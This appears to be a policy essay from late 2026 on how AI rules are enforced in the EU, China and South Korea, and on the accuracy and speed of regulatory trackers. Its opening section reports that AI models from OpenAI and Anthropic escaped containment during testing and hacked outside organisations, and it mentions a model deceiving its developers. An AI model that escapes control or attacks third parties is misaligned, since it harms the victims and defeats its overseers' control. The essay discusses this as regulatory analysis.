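In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. The Financial Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on 31 July, two days before the Commission could compel answers. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

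Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission asked in October for more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) described the same position in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

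By 6 December, the Commission had asked questions but had not opened formal proceedings, found a breach or fined either company. The headline of Constantin's October article says the EU "investigates" the companies. That is true in the everyday sense, but a database of formal investigations should not have an entry yet.

The Commission could also find that its powers don't cover these incidents. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat them as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued instead that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects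 the EU market.

The official's argument is easier to reconcile with the exemption because it depends on what happened outside the laboratory. But it would give the Commission no authority over a model that deceived its developers inside a secure test environment. The argument about risk assessment would extend the Commission's authority further, and it has some support in the Act, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. The choice between the two arguments matters a lot for AGI because many of the dangers safety researchers worry about could arise before a model is released.

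It's too early to say whether the EU's powers have changed what either company does. Both had their own good reasons to improve containment after their models hacked other organisations, so an improvement wouldn't show that the AI Act had an effect. A change that appeared only in Europe would be stronger evidence. In 2023, for instance, Google opened its chatbot Bard to EU users about four months later than to American and British users, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions.

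### China's register of generative AI services

China's measures on generative AI have been in force since August 2023, and the CAC has the power to enforce them. The best public evidence of how it uses that power is its published lists of services that have completed the required filing. The lists give the name of each service, the company, the province and the date, and they included 302 services by the end of 2024. Providers have to display their filing number, so a user can check a chatbot against the lists.

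An entry shows that a company submitted its paperwork and that officials accepted it. It doesn't include the test results or how often officials asked for changes. A missing name is harder to interpret, because the CAC may have refused the filing or still be considering it, or the company may use the model only internally, where the measures don't apply. Apps built on another company's filed model usually go through a simpler local registration and appear on separate lists, so adding the lists together would overstate the number of models.

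The filing system changed what developers did. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until 31 August, when several competitors also opened theirs. The shared date is hard to explain unless they had all been waiting for approval.

The CAC and its local offices also publish some penalties. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing warned the operator of an AI writing website and made it suspend text generation for 15 days. In June 2025 the CAC said that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. The regulator is clearly active, but the published cases mostly concern prohibited content, fake images and services that skipped the filing. They provide little information about enforcement against frontier models, and the 3,500 figure is not evidence that China polices loss of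 control.

### The order to unwind the Manus deal

China's most forceful intervention against an AI company relied on its security review of foreign investment, not on an AI rule. Manus, which makes an AI agent, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December Meta announced it was buying the company, reportedly for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal under the laws on exports, technology transfer and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission's office for reviewing the security risks of foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

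The review rules, in force since 2021, gave the office power to reverse a completed deal, and it is easy to establish that the office used that power. It is much harder to tell whether the companies have really separated. Corporate records in Singapore can show who owns the shares, and the product's terms of service can show who operates it, but neither can show whether Meta's engineers learned how the agent works or kept a copy of the code.

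Someone who followed only AI regulation would have missed the Manus case. The order concerned who could own the technology and left Manus free to build the same agent, so it should not be counted as enforcement of AI safety rules. Its main effect may be on other Chinese founders, who now have reason to expect trouble if they move abroad and sell to an American company. Penalty notices will not show whether they drop such plans.

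### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026, and the science ministry can fine companies up to 30 million won (about $20,000). But the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it won't impose fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of people's rights.

The duties still apply during the grace period, so a developer covered by the Act that hasn't assessed its model's risks is already breaking the law. A database should record the law as in force and list the grace period separately. Analysts can't infer from the absence of fines in 2026 whether companies comply.

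An analyst may not learn much from fines in 2027 either. The maximum of 30 million won is negligible for a large developer, and the EU's maximum is at least several hundred times higher. Orders to correct a problem will probably matter more, since a company that defies one also risks its reputation and its relationship with the ministry. For now, outsiders can check whether large foreign companies have named the local representatives the law requires. Risk assessments are harder to check, because developers send their documentation to the ministry.

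### Scoring countries on paper

Several indices compare how well countries govern AI. The report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference is one of the most detailed. Researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, such as whether it has binding rules for general-purpose models or an official channel for reporting incidents. They then used fixed rules to convert the answers into a tier for each of 22 indicators, from S (the highest) down to D. The report gives no overall scores or rankings.

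The report treats tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". The percentages below are the share of all assessments in each area that reached one of those tiers.

| Area | Share in tier S or A | Least common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement policy (7 of 24 countries) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Registration and auditing of AI systems (6) |
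| International coordination and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border incident notices and exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and the wider ecosystem | 27% | Governance of data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Countries are better at setting up institutions than at controlling what companies deploy. High-income countries did better overall, perhaps partly because they publish more. A "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

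The report takes some account of enforcement. To reach tier A on laws and policies, for example, a country needs at least one AI rule and at least one penalty, ban, investigation or similar action concerning a specific AI product. But one small fine since January 2024 counts as much as a hundred large ones. A decision by a data protection or competition authority also counts, so a country can reach tier A without enforcing its AI rules. The method doesn't measure whether the company involved changed its product.

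The cutoff date, 31 August 2026, also limits the report's coverage of the EU, because the Commission had held its powers over general-purpose models for only four weeks by then. The Manus order came before the cutoff but might not count, since it was about the sale of a company and not about a product.

Prabhakar and colleagues designed their August 2026 framework for seven countries (China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU. An evaluator collects each government's official documents and scores them from 1 (no provision found) to 5 (detailed and comprehensive). The scores fall under 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, people's rights, and economic and social effects. If the evaluator can't tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because there is no reliable translation, they leave the item out instead of giving it a 1.

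The framework gives no country results except in an example about legal force, where the EU and South Korea each score 5 and Singapore scores 2. These scores are correct about the status of the documents, but they don't reflect differences in enforcement. The EU was about to send its first requests for information, while South Korea had promised not to fine anyone until at least 2027.

Even the "enforceability" criterion has little effect on the overall score. It is one of six criteria in its category, and each category counts for a fifth of the score, so enforceability counts for a thirtieth. A government that went from the lowest to the highest mark on it would gain only about 0.13 points on the five-point scale. It would earn those points for provisions in its documents, such as sanctions and ways to detect violations, whether or not anyone had used them.

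Neither team claims to measure enforcement. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call their subject "readiness", and Prabhakar and colleagues state that their method doesn't estimate enforcement success. A high score therefore doesn't show that a government controls its AI companies. The indices are more useful as checklists. For example, an analyst who sees that only six of 24 countries have stable arrangements for incident reporting knows what to look for next.

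### Pressure without a penalty

Counting penalties can understate enforcement, because governments often get what they want without imposing any. A company that fixes a problem after a phone call from a regulator won't appear in a list of fines. Prabhakar and colleagues concede that reviewing documents can underrate informal practices of this kind.

Virkkunen said that some developers received none of the EU's first requests because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). So a developer that received no formal request may be under closer supervision than one that did. Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government publicly name companies that don't cooperate, and many companies would go to some trouble to avoid being named. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described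 fixing weaknesses that the AI Security Institute found in their safeguards during voluntary tests.

In China, regulators often summon a company for a talk, known as 约谈 (yuētán). They announce some of these talks but presumably not all. Other pressure becomes public only when journalists report it. In March 2026, for example, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while officials reviewed the deal.

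Analysts can sometimes infer official pressure from what companies do. During China's university entrance exams in June 2025, several leading chatbots stopped answering questions about photographs, a feature students might have used to cheat. Some told users that this was to keep the exams fair. Since competitors made the change at the same time, officials may well have asked them to. But each company also had reason to avoid being blamed for cheating, so analysts can't tell from the behaviour alone why they did it.

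Other clues include features that a company offers abroad but not at home. The prospectus it must publish before selling shares can also help, since it usually describes the company's regulatory approvals and risks. Interviews with employees can explain why a release was late, though they may blame the regulator for a delay caused more by a weak model.

Anyone who suspects that a government is applying informal pressure should say in advance what that pressure would change. Otherwise, both fines and their absence can be taken as signs that the government is strict, and no evidence could count against the claim. For instance, the Commission sent roughly ten companies guidance on external evaluation along with its safety questions. If the guidance has an effect, those companies should start publishing more about independent tests of their new models. If their safety reports look the same a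 year from now, the guidance probably didn't achieve much.

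## How complete, fast and accurate the trackers are

People who can't read Chinese, Korean or Japanese mostly learn about rules in those languages from trackers, which are databases, newsletters and indices that report the rules in English. Four measures help readers judge a tracker. Coverage is the share of relevant documents it includes. Accuracy is the share of its statements that are correct. Delay is the time between a document's publication and the tracker's report. Independence is the extent to which the tracker gathers its own information and has no stake in whether a rule looks good or bad.

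It is hard for a tracker to be fast, accurate, broad and thorough at once. An editor who waits for a second reviewer makes fewer mistakes but publishes later, and one who covers 80 countries can't read every document closely.

### Coverage

In November 2026, zh-ai-community's index of Chinese AI policy listed 40 documents. It omitted version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, the January 2026 policy on AI in manufacturing, and the rules on deep synthesis.

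Nobody has a complete list of relevant documents, so coverage is hard to calculate directly. A rough substitute is to list the documents a researcher would certainly want and count how many the tracker has. For frontier AI in China, the list might include the three versions of the Framework, the 2023 generative AI measures, the security requirements of February 2024, the national standard that followed them, the agent Opinions, the October 2026 export proposal and the new five-year plan. The index has six of these nine documents.

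The total of 40 includes three sets of measures twice, once as a draft and once as a final text. It also includes two draft laws written by scholars, although the index describes its contents as official documents.

Filtering the index by topic is riskier than reading it through. Version 1.0 of the Framework has the label "Safety", but version 3.0 doesn't. A reader who filters for safety gets two documents, both from 2024, and misses version 3.0, in which TC260 discusses deceptive and self-improving models.

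Global collections usually contain few documents for most countries. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (Ford, Rane and Leavy, 2026) contains 242 documents from 68 jurisdictions, but 45 of those jurisdictions have only one document each. The other 23 average more than eight each, and 95 of the 242 documents come from North America.

AGORA, a database run by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, has a similar imbalance. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* puts it at about 1,000 documents, most from the US federal government. According to the Observatory's *Documentation* for the dataset, staff aim to collect all federal AI laws but gather foreign documents ad hoc. Counts of AGORA's entries by country would therefore mostly reflect where staff had looked. A separate guide to the search tool, also titled *Documentation*, warns users not to draw broad conclusions about China or Britain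 from the few documents AGORA has for those countries.

The website *AI Policy Tracker Tracker* catalogues trackers and lists what they collectively miss. It reports "moderate" gaps in their coverage of enforcement, voluntary commitments and countries outside the West. These ratings are only the compiler's judgement, but the gaps matter to safety researchers because the EU's Code of Practice and the Chinese Framework are both voluntary.

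### Estimating what two lists both miss

The overlap between two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many documents exist. Ecologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

For documents, let the first list have n₁ entries, the second n₂, and let m be the number on both. If the second editor worked independently of the first, the share of the second list that also appears on the first (m/n₂) should be about the same as the first list's share of all documents (n₁/N). Rearranging gives the total:

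N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

The first list can be the zh-ai-community index, and the second can be the China section of IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker* (2025), in a copy dated 3 October 2025. The index had 32 documents by that date. The IAPP section has six entries, but one, "AI guidelines and summary of regulations", doesn't identify a particular document. Four of the other five are in the index, and the fifth, the deep synthesis rules, is not. The estimated total is therefore N ≈ 32 × 5 / 4 = 40. The two lists together contain 33 different documents, so an estimated seven documents are in neither.

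That is too low, because at least nine national documents from before October 2025 are on neither list: version 2.0 of the Framework, the mandatory labelling standard, three national standards on generative AI, the public drafts of those three standards, and the 2023 draft of the security requirements.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of second list. CSET (2025) summarized its five most noteworthy translations of Chinese generative AI standards and related documents. Two of the five are in the index, which gives N ≈ 32 × 5 / 2 = 80, twice the first estimate.

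The two results differ because the index covers some kinds of document much better than others. IAPP's editors chose well-known measures that most people would include in a list of Chinese AI policy. CSET's summary is about standards, which the index mostly leaves out. Estimating regulations and standards separately makes more sense. Longer lists would also help, because a single match changes the estimate a lot when the second list has only five documents. If the index had included the deep synthesis rules, it would have had 33 documents and the first estimate would also have been 33, so the index would have looked complete.

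Copying between trackers also makes the estimate too low. Suppose 100 relevant documents exist, one tracker has 40 of them and another has 20. If the second editor worked independently, about 8 of the 20 would be on the first list, and the formula would give 40 × 20 / 8 = 100. If the second editor instead copied 10 entries from the first tracker and found the other 10 independently, all 10 copied entries and about 4 of the others would overlap, and the estimate would fall to 40 × 20 / 14 ≈ 57. If the editor copied all 20, the estimate would be 40.

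Trackers build on one another. Oxera's *AI Policy Map* (2026) takes most of its policies from the OECD's database, and Oxera's staff add others that the database lacks. The MIT map is AGORA reclassified by a language model. Both maps disclose this, but a researcher who found the same policy in Oxera's map and the OECD database would still have only one source. The pages that repeated the wrong start date for China's agent Opinions were harder to recognise as copies because most didn't cite a source for it.

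### How long translations take

CSET records the date a Chinese text came out and the date on its own translation, so anyone can calculate the delay. The table lists eleven documents on AI.

| Document | Published in Chinese | CSET's translation | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout on AI | 26 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 2 |
| Generative AI security requirements, draft | 11 October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 28 |
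| "AI+" Opinions | 26 August 2025 | 24 September 2025 | 29 |
| Generative AI security requirements, final | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 35 |
| AI in manufacturing | 7 January 2026 | 2 March 2026 | 54 |
| AI in education | 10 April 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 94 |
| National standard on generative AI services, draft | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 202 |
| National standard on generative AI services, final | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 332 |
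| Guidelines for AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 456 |
| Data annotation standard, draft | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 573 |
| Training data standard, draft | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 583 |

The median delay is 94 days, but a few documents took more than a year, which raises the mean to 217. Even the median understates the delay, because the table leaves out documents CSET never translated. If there were nine of these, the median for all twenty would be 578 days.

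Length explains part of the spread. CSET's translation manager translated the roughly two-page Xinhua readout himself, but for the longer documents he edited translations by an outside company. The State Council's "AI+" Opinions are also long and went to the same company, yet they took only 29 days, so CSET's priorities probably matter more.

Four of the documents are successive versions of much the same rules for chatbots. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) took 28 days, and the next three versions took 35, 202 and 332 days. The later versions were presumably less urgent to translate because English readers already had an earlier one. The same may be true of CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), since CSET had already translated a draft.

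This is a sensible way to use a small budget, but the final version matters most. The final standard took effect in November 2025, almost seven months before the date on CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

Some of the delay starts in China. The authorities issued that standard on 25 April 2025 but didn't upload the full text until 30 June, so nobody outside China could translate it for 66 days. According to CSET, the standards body now often withholds full texts for months. In December 2025 CSET still hadn't found public copies of the final standards on data annotation and training data. Its translations from that autumn are of the April 2024 drafts, which the final versions had already replaced.

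Something similar happened with China's rules on ethics reviews for AI. CSET's translation of the draft appeared after the government had issued the final version in April 2026. Digital Watch reported the translation in *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*.

The start date can also change the result. CSET's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) gives three dates for the Chinese text. The text is dated 2 April, the ministry's system generated it on 8 April, and the ministry posted it on 10 April. The posting date is the fairest start for measuring a translator's speed, but someone studying how quickly China informs the public would start from 2 April.

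Other services are much faster for readers who need only a summary. Concordia AI covered version 3.0 of the Framework after nine days and the October export proposal after thirteen. The South Korean parliament passed a law on AI in public administration late on Thursday 29 January 2026. MLex published *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use* (2026) at 14:58 Seoul time (05:58 GMT) on Friday.

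Paid full translations can be quick too. One vendor advertises an English version of *Cybersecurity technology*, a Chinese standard on AI computing platforms, in four days for $369. The price doesn't indicate the quality, but a team that urgently needs one standard doesn't have to wait a year for a free translation.

### Checking a few entries

The table compares a small sample of tracker entries with the dates, issuers and outcomes in official texts and other records. The sample gives some idea of what trackers get wrong.

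| Tracker | Entries checked | Statements right | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Policy Alert | Generative AI measures; human-like AI measures; agent Opinions; South Korean decree | 10 of 12 | Two of three issuers missing; decree almost certainly mislabelled "rejected" |
| AGORA | Generative AI measures; Framework 1.0 | 1 of 3 | One date a year late, another eight days early |
| zh-ai-community | Ten Chinese documents | 8 of 10 | One date about three weeks early, another a day late |

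Digital Policy Alert's entry on the generative AI measures, *Administrative Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, gives the correct dates for the start and end of the consultation, the adoption of the measures and their entry into force. Its timeline for human-like AI, in *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*, is also correct. But its entry on the agent Opinions names only the CAC and omits the economic planning agency and the industry ministry.

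AGORA's entry for China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* gives a proposal date of 10 July 2024 and an enactment date of 10 July 2023. The CAC had published the draft in April 2023. A simple automatic check for proposal dates that fall after enactment dates would have caught the error.

The zh-ai-community index dates the Network Data Security Management Regulations to 1 September 2024, but the premier signed them on 24 September.

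The result of ten out of twelve comes from a tiny sample. Even if the statements had been chosen at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 95%. The selection wasn't random, since the decree was included because its entry already looked odd. The table shows the kinds of mistake to expect but shouldn't be used to rank the trackers.

A tracker can misstate what a law requires even if its dates are correct. AGORA's machine-written summary of the generative AI measures says they require providers to "ensure content accuracy", but the CAC softened that duty after the April 2023 draft. The page warns that no editor has reviewed the summary.

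Trackers can also be unclear about legal status. The IAPP list marks China's 2017 AI plan "in force", the same label it gives the generative AI measures, although no company can violate the plan. Morrison Foerster lists what seem to be the agent Opinions under "National Laws and Regulations" but describes them as a policy framework.

Other entries were once correct but went out of date. HLC's commercial tracker has updates from July 2026, but it still listed South Korea's AI Basic Act as "Not in-effect" six months after the Act came into force. An overview in White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* describes Japanese lawmakers as advancing a proposal for binding rules, although Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It also describes Italy as playing a prominent role in the AI Act negotiations, which ended before the EU adopted the Act in 2024.

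Even a correct entry can be hard to find. Digital Policy Alert has separate entries for different parts of the same rule and doesn't always translate the rule's title the same way. One entry uses "anthropomorphic" for the human-like AI services, while *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures* uses "humanized". A search for one word could miss the other entry, and a count of entries would include the measures more than once.

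The OECD's entry for China's recommendation rules, *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2025), has a field for the original-language title, which ought to solve this problem. The field instead contains the names of the four issuing agencies and the word for "order". Pasting this text into a Chinese search engine would bring up many other joint orders.

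### Who supplies the information

The OECD's database has the clearest problem with independence. According to *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025), official contact points from each country update it together with OECD experts. Governments therefore describe their own policies and have reason to list many initiatives and make them sound successful. An older review, *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, found that Belgium had listed a research programme begun in 1986 and Australia one begun in 1991.

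Governments know their own policies, and each entry shows who added it, but the dates beside the entries can be misleading. The entry for China's recommendation rules is marked as added by the national contact point on 9 July 2025 and updated by an OECD analyst on 25 December. An unrelated entry about the database itself, *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), has the same two dates. The OECD probably moved or edited many entries at once, so an update date doesn't mean that anyone checked the rule that day.

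Digital Policy Alert relies less on governments. According to *Our Story*, its staff personally review each new regulation and link to the official source. The tracker belongs to a Swiss non-profit foundation. In 2026 it announced paid subscriptions, which may eventually shift its coverage towards what paying customers care about.

Concordia AI is close to its subject. It is based in Beijing, and in July 2026 it held a safety forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. This gives it access to people whom foreign researchers rarely meet. But an organisation that works in China and depends on good relations there has reason to be tactful about the government. Its briefs separate "Background", "Content" and "Implications", so readers can accept its account of a rule without accepting its interpretation. In *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, for example, the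 article number for the ban is under "Content", while the view that China still encourages AI companions in principle is under "Implications".

| Tracker | Scope | Method | Funding | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Policy Navigator | Over 1,300 initiatives, more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations | Governments and OECD analysts submit entries | OECD, an organisation of governments | Governments report on themselves |
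| Digital Policy Alert | Digital policy in more than 50 jurisdictions | Staff review each change | Swiss non-profit, with paid services | Smaller countries outside its list |
| AGORA | About 1,000 AI documents | Machine-drafted summaries, then two human reviewers | Hosted by CSET, with university partners | Most countries other than the US |
| Concordia AI | AI safety in China | Analysts write briefs | Beijing social enterprise | Other countries; routine rules |
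| MLex | Regulatory news worldwide | Reporters | Subscriptions | Non-subscribers see only summaries |

The best tracker depends on the task. The OECD database is best for seeing what kinds of policy exist. *Introducing the OECD.AI Policy Navigator* suggests this use when it mentions following trends and comparing countries. The database isn't meant for news. For example, South Korea's national platform for AI training data has been running since 2017, but its entry, *AI Hub* (2026), dates from May 2026.

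Digital Policy Alert is better for following one rule from draft to adoption. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker* lists a total of 23,243 events across 12,806 policy changes. Digital Policy Alert also tracks individual bills, such as a May 2025 proposal to amend South Korea's AI Basic Act (*Partial amendment to Basic Act on the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*). *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert* (Giardini, 2025) lists coverage of the G20, EU members, Switzerland and six Southeast Asian countries, and *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025) adds eight African countries.

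AGORA is most useful for detailed research on the text of American rules, while Concordia AI is most useful for understanding why a Chinese document matters to safety. MLex suits a team that has to react within a day and can pay for it.

Readers influence some trackers directly. ChinAI is supported by voluntary payments, and its readers voted for the subject of *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Nobody in government decides what the newsletter covers, but an important standard could easily lose a vote because it is boring.

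### Asking an AI system instead

Readers can also ask a language model instead of consulting a tracker. Many tools for this use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they divide their documents into short passages, find those closest in meaning to the question, and give them to a model that writes the answer.

Ford and colleagues built a system of this kind from their 242 documents, which they divided into 38,750 passages. Legal texts are easier to split sensibly than policy papers because each article can be its own passage. If a question names an article, the system looks it up directly. For other questions about a single country, it scores passages by their distance from the question, so a lower score is better. It then multiplies the scores of enacted laws by 0.6 and those of proposed laws by 0.8, and leaves the scores of policy documents unchanged.

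This adjustment keeps commentary from displacing the law, but it can rank documents that a safety researcher needs too low. Suppose a passage from China's safety Framework has a distance of 0.5 and a less relevant passage from a Chinese law has a distance of 0.8. The law's score falls to 0.48, so it ranks above the Framework. The EU's Code of Practice would be at the same disadvantage.

The researchers tested the system on 50 questions. It failed on one because it didn't recognise the jurisdiction. GPT-4 graded the other 49 answers from 0 to 1 on faithfulness (the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support) and relevancy (how well the answer addresses the question).

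| Type of question | Faithfulness | Relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| About one jurisdiction | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Comparing jurisdictions | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Comparisons are harder because the system has to find good passages for every country. When Ford and colleagues asked it to compare the Egyptian and Indian AI strategies, it found plenty of material on Egypt but almost none on India. It reported this gap, which is much better than inventing an Indian strategy, so its answer scored 0.86 for faithfulness and zero for relevancy.

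An answer can score high on faithfulness and still be wrong if the source document is obsolete. In a comparison of the UK and Canada, the system described Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of an emerging legislative framework, and the answer scored 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.97 for relevancy. But the system was using the 2022 text, and the bill had died in January 2025, when Canada's Parliament was prorogued. Correct answers can also score low. One about the EU's right to erasure scored only 0.5 for faithfulness because the retrieved passages were fragments.

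The system probably does worse on foreign-language texts, but the published scores don't report these separately. Only 47 of the documents are in their original language. The researchers say the search model handles several languages well, but its developers trained it mainly on English. A search in English might therefore miss the relevant passage in a Korean decree, even if the model that writes the answer handles Korean well.

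*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a different task, judging whether a company complies with a rule. Each model was given 120 fictional extracts from companies' technical documentation, along with the relevant article of the EU's AI Act, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely the system described was to comply. The researchers compared these ratings with those of legal experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, came within one point of the experts' median on all but 7 of the extracts. At the other extreme, o3 mini was more lenient than the experts on 54% of the extracts and stricter on only 2%.

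The researchers supplied the law, so the models didn't have to find it. The experts agreed only moderately (0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and for one credit-scoring system their ratings were 1, 5 and 5. The test covered high-risk systems but not the duties for frontier models. So the results suggest that models can apply a clear provision about as well as a junior lawyer, but they don't show that a model will notice a new provision.

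Today's models are much stronger than those in either study and can search official websites. They will misread fewer passages, but they still can't cite a standard that China hasn't made public. Trackers are also opening their databases to AI assistants. Digital Policy Alert demonstrated its connection by asking for an overview of AI regulation "around the world", but the answer could cover only the countries in the database. Users can check any such tool's claims by asking for the original title, the date and the exact sentence behind each one, then comparing them with the official text.

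### A routine for a small team

Two or three people can follow the main rules in China, South Korea, Japan, the EU and the UK if they use trackers to find documents and read the documents themselves for the claims that matter.

Each week, someone should check one specialist newsletter and one broad database for each jurisdiction, preferably two that don't copy from each other. For China, the CAC's and TC260's own announcements are worth adding, including those on social media. SESEC's *Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), for example, is based on an explanation that TC260 posted on its social media account. Machine translation is good enough for deciding whether a document deserves more time.

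It is reasonable to take a document's existence, its subject and a link from a tracker. The team should open the original before relying on:

- a date on which duties begin
- a claim that something is binding, banned or withdrawn
- a threshold or a definition
- a quotation, or any wording that an argument depends on
- anything on which two trackers disagree

The record for each document should include its original title and number, all its issuers, its legal status and each of its dates, with a link and a saved copy. Each important claim needs the original sentence beside it, with the name of whoever checked the translation and the date they checked it. It also helps to note which tracker reported the document first and when, so that after a year the team can see which trackers were fast and which missed documents it found elsewhere.

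A spreadsheet can catch some mistakes automatically by flagging an adoption date earlier than the proposal date, a rule marked "not in force" after its start date, or a draft that nobody has checked for three months.

When someone finds an error, the team should correct the entry but keep the old wording with the date and reason for the change. It should then check other entries that used the same source and tell anyone who received the wrong information. It should also report the error to the tracker. CSET, AGORA and Digital Policy Alert all invite corrections, and a single report can get the entry corrected for all later readers.

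A check of 20 randomly chosen entries against the originals is worth repeating every few months, even after one finds no errors. If all 20 are right, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%.
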